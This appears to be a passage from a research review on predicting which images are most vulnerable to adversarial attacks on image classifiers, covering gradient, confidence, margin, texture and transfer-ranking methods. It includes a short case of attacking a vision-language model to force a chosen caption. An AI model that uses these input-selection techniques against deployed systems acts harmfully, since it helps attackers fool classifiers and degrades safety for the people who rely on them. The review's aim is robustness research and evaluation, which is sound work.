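Raina and Gales checked the second problem by comparing FGSM with five other attacks on the same networks. PGD and the basic iterative method are closely related to FGSM, but the other three work quite differently. The Carlini-Wagner attack and L-BFGS solve an optimisation problem for each image, and the attack designed by Papernot and colleagues changes a few pixels by a lot, whereas FGSM changes every pixel slightly. The rank correlations with FGSM's perturbation sizes ranged from about 0.82 to 0.95 across three networks and two datasets. FGSM and PGD therefore don't agree just because they are similar,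 although all six attacks follow the same network's gradients, so misleading gradients could affect them all in the same places.

Even a correlation of 0.82 leaves much disagreement about which images are weakest. If the two sets of distances followed a joint normal distribution, only about 60% of the weakest tenth under one attack would also be in the weakest tenth under the other.

In 2015, Papernot and colleagues had already proposed two summaries that need less computation. Their hardness measure is the average distortion their attack needs to turn digits of one class into another, taken over a range of success rates. It still requires running the attack, and it ranks pairs of classes rather than single images. Their adversarial distance applies to one image and one wrong class. It is the share of pixels the attack cannot usefully change at its first step, so an image with a value near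 1 should be hard to push into that class. It takes one gradient computation per image instead of a whole attack.

### Counting zeros in the gradient

In *Quantifying and Exploiting Adversarial Vulnerability*, Karunanayake, Silva and colleagues (2025) use a similar measure, the percentage of components that are zero after they clip the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Inputs with a low percentage tend to be easier to attack. A small change to a pixel with a zero component does not change the loss, so an attacker can use more of the pixels in an image with few zeros.

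The first section's linear example shows why this can work. With the usual logistic loss, the gradient for each coordinate has size $(1-p)\,|w_i|$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the correct class and $w_i$ is the weight. For model 1, with weights (3, 4), counting anything below 0.025 as zero gives:

| Input | Distance to boundary | Gradient sizes | Share of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.28 | 0.59, 0.79 | 0% |
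| b | 0.4 | 0.36, 0.48 | 0% |
| c | 1.0 | 0.020, 0.027 | 50% |
| a | 1.4 | 0.003, 0.004 | 100% |

The share of zeros ranks the inputs correctly, except that it ties d and b. In a linear model, this share is only a coarse version of confidence, because $1-p$ is the only part of the gradient that differs between inputs. In a deep network, the gradient also depends on the image in other ways.

Across the datasets Karunanayake and colleagues tested, the inputs with the lowest percentage of zeros were on average 34.5% more susceptible to attack than randomly chosen ones. They report that the measure transfers between architectures, so an attacker can compute it on their own network and discard unpromising inputs before attacking someone else's. This filtering outperformed attacks made on a stand-in network by an average of 44.9% and attacks that query the target by an average of 30.4%, and it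 helped most at small perturbation sizes.

However, an image can have a small gradient and still be close to the decision boundary. A network can be so confident that its loss is almost flat around the image, and a gradient-based attack is then likely to fail. The percentage of zeros would correctly predict that failure but wrongly suggest that the image is strong. The comparison with query-based attacks is therefore more convincing, because many of those attacks never use a gradient.

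Karunanayake, in *Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Perspectives on Deep Neural Network Robustness*, concludes from this measure that some inputs are inherently more susceptible to attack. Transfer between architectures does not establish this, because the networks may have learned the same fragile patterns from the same data.

### Confidence on the unaltered image

Confidence takes even less computation, because it needs no gradient. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak and colleagues tried several measures of confidence on their ImageNet images. One is the ratio of the second-highest class probability to the highest. The ratio is 0.8 for a network that gives 50% to "husky" and 40% to "Eskimo dog", and about 0.01 for one that gives its top two classes 95% and 1%.

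The ratio correlated at 0.52 with an image's transfer count, the number of surrogate-target pairs in which an attack on it transferred. Its correlation with perturbation size was −0.62 in the $\ell_2$ norm and −0.63 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. If these are ordinary linear correlations, the ratio accounts for about 27% of the variation in transfer count and 38% of the variation in $\ell_2$ size. The correlation with transfer count was similar when confidence was measured by one minus the highest probability (0.50) or the mean squared error of the probabilities (0.53), but only 0.29 with a measure based on the Wasserstein distance.

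Sorting the images by this ratio separates the easy ones from the hard ones quite well. The table gives averages for attacks made on one vision transformer, ViT-B, and tested on a larger one, ViT-L.

| Images, by probability ratio | PGD transfer | Carlini-Wagner transfer | PGD perturbation size ($\ell_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 27.5% | 3.8% | 7.14 |
| Lowest quarter | 32.2% | 5.3% | 7.10 |
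| All images | 44.7% | 14.6% | 6.49 |
| Highest quarter | 63.0% | 30.8% | 5.67 |
| Highest tenth | 72.8% | 44.2% | 4.98 |

With the Carlini-Wagner attack, images in the highest tenth by ratio transferred nearly 12 times as often as those in the lowest tenth. The ratio identifies fragile images more reliably than hard ones, as Ozbulak and colleagues also conclude. With PGD, the highest tenth lies 28 points above the average and the lowest tenth only 17 points below it, and more than a quarter of the images with the lowest ratios still fooled the unseen model.

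On ImageNet, the ratio probably works partly because some classes hardly differ, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and a network tends to split its probability between them.

### The same score on robust models

A network turns its raw scores for the classes, called logits, into probabilities with an exponential function. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the highest and second-highest logits, the ratio of the two probabilities is

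$$\frac{p_2}{p_1} = e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}.$$

The gap $z_1 - z_2$ is the logit margin, so ranking images by the ratio is the same as ranking them by logit margin. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, tested how well this margin tracks the distance to the boundary on adversarially trained networks, where it works much better.

Their reasoning starts from the network's last layer, which is a linear classifier working on internal features instead of pixels. With $w_i$ for the weights of class $i$, the $\ell_2$ distance in feature space to the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is

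$$\frac{z_i - z_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|}.$$

If all class weight vectors are equally far apart, the logit margin is proportional to the distance to the nearest boundary in feature space. The margin can then replace the distance in pixel space if the earlier layers preserve how images rank by distance to the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if, for every pair of inputs, the one closer to the boundary in pixel space also has the smaller logit margin. A linear classifier always has this property, because an input's distance to the boundary is its score divided by a constant.

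They prove that margin consistency is both necessary and sufficient for a cut-off on the logit margin to separate the weak inputs from the rest at every budget. If the two orders match, such a cut-off always exists. If some pair of inputs is in the opposite order, then at a budget between their two distances, only one of them is weak. That one has the larger logit margin, so any cut-off that flags it also flags the other.

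To see how close real networks come, Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 robust CIFAR-10 models and 13 robust CIFAR-100 models, mostly from RobustBench. They estimated the distance from each of the 10,000 test images to the decision boundary with FAB, an attack that searches for the nearest boundary point with no limit on the size of the perturbation. To check these estimates, they compared the share of images that were correctly classified and more than 8/255 from the boundary with the robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

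Kendall's $\tau$ measures agreement as the share of image pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It was between 0.68 and 0.82 for 17 of the CIFAR-10 models and between 0.74 and 0.85 for all the CIFAR-100 models. At a typical value of 0.75, the logit margin orders 87.5% of pairs correctly. For the same models, a cut-off that caught 95% of the images that were weak at 8/255 also wrongly flagged 12% to 33% of the others.

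The other two CIFAR-10 models had a $\tau$ of only 0.28 and 0.43. The same 95% cut-off wrongly flagged about 83% of the robust images on each, so it was nearly useless. Low overall robustness does not explain the failures, since one of the two models has a robust accuracy of 63.9%, among the highest in the group. Both models' training methods directly maximise the distance between the images and the boundary, which may have changed the distances without changing the logits to match.

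For these two models, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small extra network that takes the internal features as input and predicts the distance, using 5,000 training images with measured distances. This raised $\tau$ to 0.57 and 0.62 and lowered the false alarms to 51% and 33%. The features therefore contained information about the distance that the logit margin lacked.

As a defence, the method is vulnerable to an attacker who pushes the image farther into the wrong class, which can produce a large logit margin. Ngnawé and colleagues report that the adversarial examples from their distance measurements had margins much smaller than the cut-off, so the detector would flag them too. However, those examples came from FAB, which searches for points right on the boundary, where the two highest logits are almost equal by definition. They leave attacks designed against the score to future work.

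Margin consistency also applies only to using a network to predict its own weak inputs, not another network's. The measured distances could help with predicting across networks, because they were taken on the same 10,000 images for 19 CIFAR-10 models. Correlating the distances between models would directly test whether robust models are weakest on the same inputs.

### A detector trained on three networks and tested on a fourth

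Raina and Gales built a detector for the harder case, in which nobody has access to the target model. They let it learn from three networks (a VGG, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet) and kept a fourth, a wide residual network, as the unseen target. The target correctly classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 test images and 81.6% of CIFAR-100 test images.

1. They set aside a fifth of the training images and used FGSM to find the smallest successful perturbation for each one on each of the three seen networks.
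2. They labelled an image attackable for a network if this perturbation was below 0.05, and robust if it was above 0.39.
3. For each seen network, they trained a small detector with one hidden layer. Its input is the network's internal encoding of an image, and its output is the probability that the image is attackable for that network.
4. For a new image, they averaged the three probabilities and raised the average to a power:

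$$P(\text{attackable for every model}) \approx \left[\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} p_k\right]^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \geq 1.$$

Raina and Gales trained a second set of detectors for robust images in the same way. The power $\alpha$ lowers the probabilities to allow for the number of models, but it does not change the order of the images. It therefore does not affect the results, because they try every cut-off and keep the best.

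They scored the forecasts with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that really are attackable) with recall (the share of attackable images that the detector flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

For comparison, they also ranked the images by confidence, using either the average confidence of the three seen networks or the confidence of the target itself. The second option is unavailable to anyone who can't run the target. These are the scores for attackable images, under four definitions of what the detector should find:

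| Attackable for | CIFAR-10: detector | CIFAR-10: seen networks' confidence | CIFAR-10: target's confidence | CIFAR-100: detector | CIFAR-100: seen networks' confidence | CIFAR-100: target's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target | 0.683 | 0.681 | 0.693 | 0.874 | 0.851 | 0.845 |
| All four networks | 0.682 | 0.643 | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.827 | 0.792 |
| The target, but not all three others | 0.206 | 0.209 | 0.239 | 0.271 | 0.261 | 0.263 |
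| The target alone | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

And for robust images:

| Robust for | CIFAR-10: detector | CIFAR-10: seen networks' confidence | CIFAR-10: target's confidence | CIFAR-100: detector | CIFAR-100: seen networks' confidence | CIFAR-100: target's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target | 0.435 | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.385 | 0.161 | 0.134 |
| All four networks | 0.251 | 0.090 | 0.030 | 0.565 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
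| The target, but not all three others | 0.422 | 0.485 | 0.486 | 0.286 | 0.141 | 0.119 |
| The target alone | 0.254 | 0.288 | 0.300 | 0.055 | 0.061 | 0.042 |

The scores for attackable images look better than they are. A detector that flags every image has perfect recall, and its precision equals $p$, the share of images that are attackable, so its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

If two-thirds of the images are attackable, flagging all of them scores 0.8. Raina and Gales chose the best cut-off for each method, so no method should score lower than flagging every image would. Flagging every image could therefore have scored at most the lowest score in each row. For images attackable for all four networks, that limit is 0.643 on CIFAR-10 and 0.792 on CIFAR-100, and the detector scored only 0.04 higher on each.

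The detector is much more impressive on images that are robust for all four networks. On CIFAR-100, flagging every image would give an F1 of at most 0.026, and the detector scored 0.565. That score requires a precision of at least 39%, while at most 1.3% of all the images are robust for all four networks. The images it flagged were therefore at least 30 times as likely as an average image to be robust for all four. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives a precision of at least 14%, while at most 1.5% of the images are robust for all four.

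Raina and Gales conclude that uncertainty is an inadequate proxy for distance to the decision boundary. Their results support this for universally robust images but provide little support for attackable ones. On CIFAR-10, the target model's own confidence identified attackable images better than the detector did in three of the four rows of results. The conclusion also doesn't extend to adversarially trained networks, because the logit margin works well there.

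The meaning of "robust" in this experiment is also uncertain. If the thresholds use the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, 0.39 is more than twelve times the standard CIFAR-10 budget, and PGD fools ordinary networks on nearly every image even at that standard budget. The robust images are then probably ones on which FGSM's single large step keeps failing, even though the boundary is near. Raina and Gales repeated the test with PGD distances and lowered the thresholds to 0.03 and 0.10 because PGD is stronger. The detector's scores for universally attackable images were 0.777 on CIFAR-10 and 0.893 on CIFAR-100, again slightly higher than the scores for confidence. For universally robust images, the detector's scores fell to 0.048 and 0.233, still well above the best scores for confidence, 0.008 and 0.006.

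The detectors learn from encodings that also reveal an image's class, so a detector could do fairly well just by recognising the classes that are easiest to attack.

### How many images only one network fails on

The F1 scores for flagging everything also put a limit on how many images fall under each definition. If the lowest best score in a row is $F$, then $F \geq 2p/(1+p)$, which rearranges to

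$$p \leq \frac{F}{2-F}.$$

For CIFAR-10 images that are attackable only for the target model, $F$ is 0.006, so $p$ is at most $0.006/1.994$, or about 0.3%. The other limits are calculated the same way. Raina and Gales don't report any of the shares given here, which are all derived from their published scores.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackable for the target | at most 52% | at most 73% |
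| Attackable for the target, but not all three others | at most 11% | at most 15% |
| Attackable for the target alone | at most 0.3% | at most 0.9% |
| Robust for the target | at most 28% | at most 7% |
| Robust for the target alone | at most 15% | at most 2% |

Almost no images were attackable only on the unseen network. Far more could have been robust only on that network, though the shares in the last row are upper limits.

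On CIFAR-10, 0.3% is low compared with what unrelated weaknesses would produce. If each network is weak on a share $q$ of the images and the four sets of weak images are unrelated, the share attackable only on the target is $q(1-q)^3$. This is 6.25% at $q$ = 50%, and about 1% or more for any $q$ between 1% and the 52% limit, at least three times the share that the scores allow. The evidence is weaker on CIFAR-100. At the limit of $q$ = 73%, unrelated weaknesses would leave about 1.4% of images attackable only on the target, not much more than the 0.9% allowed.

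This calculation assumes that the networks are equally strong. If the target was weak on half the CIFAR-10 images and each seen network on 82%, unrelated weaknesses would also give about 0.3%. One could check the assumption using the share of images on which each seen network was weak at a threshold of 0.05.

A difference in overall strength could also explain the asymmetry between attackable and robust images. Suppose all four networks rank the images identically, but every image is farther from the target's boundary than from the other networks' boundaries. Then many images could be robust for the target alone, but none could be attackable for it alone. If Raina and Gales had kept a weaker network as the unseen target, the asymmetry might have been reversed. The small number of images attackable for the target alone fits well with shared weaknesses, but other networks may have more weaknesses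 of their own.

The definition is also very strict, since all three of the other networks have to resist. The second row of the table is consistent with up to 11% or 15% of images being attackable for the target while at least one other network resists. Most of the disagreement between the networks could be of this milder kind.

### Spending adversarial training on the weak images

Raina and Gales also tried using the detector to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training by attacking only some of the images. They used it to rank the CIFAR-10 images they had set aside, made adversarial examples from the top-ranked ones, and trained the wide residual network further on those examples. They then attacked the retrained network with PGD at a budget of 0.03.

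They compared the detector's ranking with a random order and with a ranking by the target's own uncertainty. The detector's ranking gave the most robust network whatever fraction of the images they attacked, and attacking 40% of them was enough for competitive robustness. It did so even though the detector had learned nothing from the target. This suggests that the weaknesses the detector learned from the other three networks also mattered for the target.

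The result appears to conflict with that of Dong and colleagues, who found that adversarial training on the less stable half of CIFAR-10 gave much lower robustness than training on the stable half. However, the two experiments differed in how they selected images and trained networks. Dong and colleagues ranked images by their behaviour during adversarial training and trained on one half from the start, while Raina and Gales ranked them by distance from the decision boundary of ordinary networks and continued training a finished network. An image close to an ordinary network's boundary may be easy for a robust network to learn, and such images would be the most useful to attack.

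### Ranking finished adversarial examples

An attacker can go a step further and make the adversarial examples first, then use several networks to choose among them. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, treat the unseen target as a random draw from the set $F$ of networks that fit what the attacker knows about it. The expected transferability of an adversarial example $x'$ with correct label $y$ is the probability that it fools such a network:

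$$S(x') = P_{f \sim F}\big(f(x') \neq y\big).$$

The simplest estimate is the share of a few available networks that the example fools. With three networks, however, this can take only four values, and a large number of examples may tie for first place. Levy and colleagues therefore replace each yes or no with the probability that the network gives to the wrong classes. With $\sigma_y(f_j(x'))$ for network $j$'s probability for the correct class, the score over $m$ networks is

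$$S(x') \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(1 - \sigma_y\big(f_j(x')\big)\Big).$$

Suppose the three networks assign the correct class probabilities of 40%, 30% and 20% on one example, and 5%, 2% and 2% on another. Both examples may fool all three networks, but the first scores 0.70 and the second 0.97. The second is the better choice because it is farther past all three networks' decision boundaries.

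The first test used ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with a budget of 1/255. PGD examples fooled the surrogate 98% of the time but fooled a target of the same design only about 20% of the time. Ranking the examples with three other networks raised the success rate among the top-ranked examples. The probability score did better than the simple count, especially among the highest-ranked examples.

Levy and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, chest X-rays and road signs. They made the adversarial examples on one architecture, ranked them with three others, and tested them on a fifth, except that a vision transformer of a different size could help rank examples meant for a vision transformer. They removed all images that the networks misclassified without an attack, and measured the success rate among the $k$ highest-ranked examples for every $k$.

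The number of examples that fool the target limits how well any ranking can do. If 200 out of 1,000 fool it, a perfect ranking has a success rate of 100% for the top 200, 50% for the top 400, and 20% for the full list. Levy and colleagues report that their ranking stayed close to the best possible rate on all four datasets and for all combinations of architectures. The top few choices were often nearly certain to work, and for longer lists the gap from the best possible rate was at most about 20%.

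Levy and colleagues also ranked images by the surrogate's confidence in the unaltered image, or by how much random noise changed that confidence. These rankings helped in only 45 of 100 combinations, and only when the attacker chose a single image. This is surprising given the correlation of 0.52 on ImageNet, but they say earlier work measured confidence on the target itself, which their attacker can't do. One surrogate's confidence is a poorer guide than the target's own, and the other experiments also differ in attack budget.

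Good results for this ranking mean that an example that strongly fools three architectures usually fools another one too. This is further evidence that models share weaknesses, although the networks learned from the same data. It is weaker evidence about inputs, because the score describes one perturbation of an image rather than the image itself.

### Good odds without certainty

Katzir and Elovici concluded that an attacker cannot tell whether a given adversarial example will fool a given target. Levy and colleagues cite this result and still raise the success rate far above average. The two findings are compatible because an attacker who can choose among many candidates does not need to know whether each one will work.

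Suppose an attacker has 1,000 candidate inputs. One hundred of them each have an 80% chance of fooling a randomly chosen target model, and the other 900 each have a chance of about 13%. An attacker who picks at random succeeds 20% of the time. One who can identify the better group succeeds 80% of the time, though any single attempt can still fail. An imperfect ranking also helps, because even if only half of the top-ranked candidates belong to the better group, their success rate is about 47%.

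Ranking helps most when the candidates' chances of success vary widely, as transfer rates did across examples in Katzir and Elovici's CIFAR-10 experiment. If all 1,000 candidates had the same 20% chance, no ranking could improve on it.

Someone who has to attack one particular image, such as their own passport photograph, can still generate many perturbations of it and use the same score to pick one, but they can't swap a strong image for a weak one. Making several attempts also helps less than it would if the attempts were independent. Three independent attempts, each with an 80% chance of success, would all fail less than 1% of the time, but three attempts on the same image are likely to fail together if that image is unusually strong.

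Defenders can use the same ranking to test their own networks. An average transfer rate of 20% describes an attacker who chooses examples at random, so it can make a network seem safer than it is. Levy and colleagues propose reporting the success rate among the $k$ highest-ranked examples instead, which is closer to what a careful attacker would achieve.

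## Predicting vulnerability from the image alone

Every prediction method in the previous section uses at least one trained network, so its accuracy could come from properties of the image or from training data that the networks share. A score computed from the pixels, without the target model or a substitute for it, avoids part of this problem. If the score predicts which images are easy to attack on many different models, some of their vulnerability can be predicted from the image alone.

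A score computed from the image alone could predict which images are easy to attack, but it couldn't prove that the weakness is inherent to the image. Suppose every network trained on ImageNet learns to rely on fine texture. All of these networks might then be easy to fool on images with little texture, and a texture score would predict the failures. But a classifier that relied on shape might resist attack on the same images.

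### Object texture intensity

Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, proposed a score of this kind, object texture intensity. They had noticed that attacks succeed more often on images with a small object and on images with weak texture and low contrast. Photographs of harps that resisted attack usually showed larger harps, and murky underwater pictures of sturgeon were generally easier to attack than clear pictures taken above water. The score combines object size and texture:

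1. Mark the object with a mask that is 1 on its pixels and 0 on the background.
2. Apply an edge filter, which gives large values where brightness changes sharply and values near zero in smooth areas. Liang and colleagues use the Sobel filter, which compares the pixels on either side of each point.
3. Add up the absolute filter values inside the mask.
4. Divide by the size of the image, which is the number of colour channels $C$ times the height $H$ times the width $W$.

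As a formula, with $m(x)$ for the mask, $f * x$ for the filtered image and $\odot$ for multiplication pixel by pixel,

$$\text{OTI}(x) = \frac{1}{C \times H \times W}\,\big\|\,m(x) \odot (f * x)\,\big\|_1.$$

Take an invented grey picture of a pole, four pixels high and six wide, in which all four rows are the same. The Sobel filter then gives four times the difference between a pixel's right and left neighbours:

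| One row of the picture | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Filter value | 0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | −1.6 | −2.4 | 0 |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute value inside the mask | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

Each row contributes 4.0, so the total is 16 and the score is 16/24, or about 0.67. A low score predicts that the image is easy to attack. The score would fall to 0.17 if the pole stood out from the background only a quarter as much, and to 0.33 if the same pole stood in a picture twice as wide.

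Liang and colleagues also tested the score's two components separately. In every comparison, the combined score predicted vulnerability better than either the object's share of the image or the texture of the whole image. The object's share usually predicted it better than whole-image texture.

### Attack success on low-scoring images

They ranked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images by the score and took the lowest tenth. In the main test, they made adversarial examples on a convolutional network (ResNet-50) or a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and tried them on eight other networks. The table shows how much higher the attacks' average success rate was for the lowest-scoring tenth than for images chosen at random.

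| Attack | Surrogate | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16 | 13.39 |
| One chosen wrong class | ResNet-50 | 6.79 |
| Any wrong class, several surrogates at once | Three groups of networks | 13.55 |
| Adversarially trained targets | ResNet-50 | 12.24 |

Liang and colleagues report these gains as percentages, but they define a gain as one success rate minus another, so the figures are almost certainly percentage points. If attacks succeeded on 60% of all images, a gain of 13.39 points would mean they succeeded on about 73% of the lowest-scoring tenth.

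In Ozbulak and colleagues' experiment with two transformers, attacks on the 10% of images where the network was least decisive transferred 28 percentage points more often than average. The texture score seems to separate images about half as well, though it was tested on different attacks and images.

Two more attacks used only the target model's outputs and searched for a small perturbation of each image. In a sample of 1,000 images, the low-scoring images needed smaller perturbations. Of all the tests, this one comes closest to measuring the minimal perturbation.

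All the results come from single runs, but this is a minor problem on ImageNet. The lowest tenth contains 5,000 images, so the success rate of one attack on one target has a standard error of at most 0.7 percentage points.

### Images that were already misclassified

The way Liang and colleagues count successes is a bigger problem. Their success rate is the share of all selected images that the target gets wrong after the attack, and they describe no step that removes images the target already got wrong before it. Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020) had pointed out in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* that an attack on such an image succeeds by default. Liang and colleagues say that small objects and weak textures make images difficult to classify, so the lowest-scoring tenth probably contains more images that the target got wrong before the attack.

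Let $e$ be the share of images that the target gets wrong without an attack, and $s$ the share of the others that the attack breaks. If the images that were wrong stay wrong, the reported success rate is

$$e + (1-e)\,s.$$

Suppose the attack breaks the same fraction $s$ of correctly classified images at every score, so that the score does not predict vulnerability. If ordinary error is higher by $\Delta e$ in the lowest-scoring tenth, the reported gain is $(1-s)\,\Delta e$. To produce the whole gain of 13.39, ordinary error would have to be 27 points higher if the attack breaks half of the correctly classified images, and 67 points higher if it breaks 80% of them. Ordinary difficulty could therefore explain part of the gain on undefended networks but probably not all of it, at least where the attacks transfer well.

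A difference in ordinary error could explain the gain on adversarially trained targets much more easily, because attacks made on ordinary networks rarely fool these models, as Wang and colleagues found. Liang and colleagues used stronger transfer attacks, but if these broke 5% of the correctly classified images, a 13-point difference in ordinary error would account for the entire gain of 12.24 points. The gain is therefore weak evidence that low-scoring images are more vulnerable on robust models.

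The targeted attacks give better evidence, because a model that misclassifies an unaltered photograph will seldom pick the attack's chosen wrong class out of 1,000. If Liang and colleagues counted only that class as a success, ordinary errors are very unlikely to explain the gain of 6.79 points. Repeating the analysis on images that each target model classifies correctly would be a simple way to settle the question for the other attacks.

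### The object mask

On ImageNet, the score that Liang and colleagues call model-free depends on a mask drawn by a trained network, VST, which finds the most eye-catching object in a picture. If VST marks only part of an object because the object is blurred or half hidden, the score falls, and the same blur could also make the object hard for a classifier to recognize. Some of the score's predictive power may therefore come from VST's errors.

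Their test on medical images avoids this by using doctors' hand-drawn outlines as the masks. The networks had to outline polyps in 200 pictures of the gut, and the attack used a budget of 4/255. Under attack, the networks outlined low-scoring polyps less accurately than high-scoring ones.

However, the accuracy measures penalise the same error more heavily on small objects. One of them divides the overlap between the true and predicted outlines by the total area they cover. For a square polyp 20 pixels wide, a predicted outline that is two pixels too small on every side scores 64%. The same error on a polyp 100 pixels wide scores 92%. Small polyps, which tend to have low texture scores, would therefore score worse even if an attack moved every outline by the same distance. Measuring how much the attack lowers each image's accuracy would be more informative. A larger set of pictures would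 also help, since a tenth of this one is only 20.

### Why weak texture might matter

Liang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that shrinking or blurring an object removes evidence for its class, which moves the image closer to the decision boundary. The linear example in the first section shows how this can happen for every model at once. Halving the coordinates of input a, from (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5), halves its distance to both models' boundaries, from 1.4 to 0.7. The same would happen with any other weights, as long as the boundary passes through the origin.

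This explanation supports the view that the weakness lies in the input, and it is consistent with the finding that low-scoring images needed smaller perturbations. But those experiments compared different photographs, which also differ in class, background and pose. A more direct test would enlarge or sharpen the object in one photograph and measure whether the minimal perturbation grows.

The second explanation concerns spatial frequency. The low frequencies of an image are its broad areas of light and dark, and the high frequencies are its fine texture and sharp edges. Liang and colleagues argue that adversarial perturbations have much of their energy in the middle and high frequencies, and that an object with strong texture therefore withstands them better.

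They cite *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), but its results fit this argument only for convolutional networks. Chen and colleagues removed the high frequencies from attacked CIFAR-10 images and then gradually restored them. As the finer detail returned, the accuracy of convolutional networks rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. For vision transformers, accuracy on attacked and unaltered images already differed by 10 to 20 points with only the low frequencies present, and the attack worked mainly through low and middle frequencies. If frequency were the main reason for the score's success, the score should work less well when transformers are involved. Yet it also did clearly better than random selection when the attacks came from ViT-B/16.

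Earlier work also gives reasons for caution. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that perturbations made on an ordinary network concentrate in the high frequencies, but that removing those frequencies does not make the network robust. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) argues that the pattern depends on the dataset and that researchers generalised too far from CIFAR-10. According to *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023), the pattern also depends on which frequencies the model relies on most. If so, texture would protect an image only against models that rely on certain frequencies, which fits the view that models share weaknesses because of what they learned.

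Researchers disagree about which images the frequency argument predicts will be easier to attack. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) finds that ordinary networks rely more on high-frequency features and that these are easier to disturb. An object recognised mainly by its fine texture could then be an easy target. But *It Is All About Data*, a 2023 survey by Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, describes evidence that images with more low-frequency content are more susceptible to universal perturbations (single perturbations designed to work on most images). That evidence agrees with Liang and colleagues.

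### Other image statistics

Pestana and colleagues tested texture several years earlier and found the opposite relationship. They downloaded about a million photographs and kept the 434,337 that three convolutional networks all classified correctly. Only 15,554 of these (3.6%) were still classified correctly by all three after a PGD attack at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01.

They then described each image with 72 texture statistics and trained simple classifiers to separate these robust images from an equal number of non-robust ones. The best classifier was right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 88% for neural networks trained on the images themselves. The most useful statistic was dissimilarity, the average difference in brightness between nearby pixels. Images with higher dissimilarity were more likely to be non-robust.

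Dissimilarity measures nearly the same thing as the whole-image texture measure used by Liang and colleagues, who found that images with weaker texture were easier to attack. Counting ordinary errors may explain part of the conflict. Pestana and colleagues began with correctly classified photographs, so ordinary difficulty should matter less in their result. Differences between classes may also contribute, since 396 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes had no robust images, and texture statistics can partly reveal the class.

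Those images were also more robust on other architectures. Pestana and colleagues attacked four networks that had not been used to choose the images. At the same budget, these networks still classified 41% to 58% of the robust images correctly, but none of the non-robust ones.

Image statistics also predict attack results in some tasks other than classification. *T-MLA* (2025) attacked neural networks that compress images and found that pictures with lower entropy, meaning more predictable content, lost more visual quality. The correlation was −0.579 on one set of photographs and −0.241 on two others. For those two sets, the researchers excluded low-entropy pictures that lost little quality, treating them as outliers. These pictures contradict the relationship most, so the correlation over all pictures is probably weaker. *Attack Intensity is Target-Related* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026)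 reports that the perturbation needed to mislead a system that follows an object through a video depends strongly on the object's visual complexity and number of regions.

Resolution also matters, although it describes a whole dataset more than a single image. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), the average squared change per pixel on one dataset fell from 0.000667 for images 64 pixels wide to 0.0000432 for images 400 pixels wide. If the images are square, the larger ones have 39 times as many pixels, so the perturbation's total $\ell_2$ length grew by about 60%. Whether high-resolution images are more vulnerable therefore depends on whether the perturbation is measured per pixel or over the whole image.

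Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupted but Correct*, tested object texture intensity on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that describes pictures in words. They altered 200 photographs to make the model describe each one as a coconut, and recorded the loss remaining after they attacked the part of the model that processes images. A low loss means an easy attack, so the texture score should correlate positively with the loss. The correlation was −0.050, indistinguishable from zero. With 200 images, the true value is unlikely to be above about 0.09.

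The masks were hand-drawn, so a poor saliency network can't explain the failure. Texture over the whole image did correlate weakly with the loss (−0.275), so more textured images tended to be easier to attack, as Pestana and colleagues had found. Nine image statistics together predicted only about 7% of the variation.

Arokiaraj and colleagues suggest that texture measures fail here because the model uses a vision transformer, but Liang and colleagues' score worked on attacks made with a vision transformer. The difference in task seems an equally likely reason, and the experiment used only one model and one target caption. The subject of the image mattered more than its texture. The full attack succeeded on 50% to 67% of truck and train images but on none of the bird or bed images, even though those had similar or stronger texture.

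## Whether the same pattern holds for text

An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to see, but edits to text are discrete, such as replacing one word with another. Readers can usually see these edits, so most text attacks are designed to preserve the meaning instead of hiding the change. Sometimes the meaning changes anyway. If an edit turns a favourable film review into an unfavourable one, a classifier is correct to change its answer.

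### Measuring the size of an edit

The simplest measure of an edit is the number of changed words, but one word can reverse a sentence. Many newer attacks use sentence embeddings instead. A trained encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers, scaled to length 1, and the size of the edit is the cosine distance between the original's list $h$ and the edited version's list $\tilde{h}$:

$$G(x, \tilde{x}) = 1 - h \cdot \tilde{h}.$$

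The distance is 0 for identical sentences and should be small for sentences that mean nearly the same thing, if the encoder is reliable.

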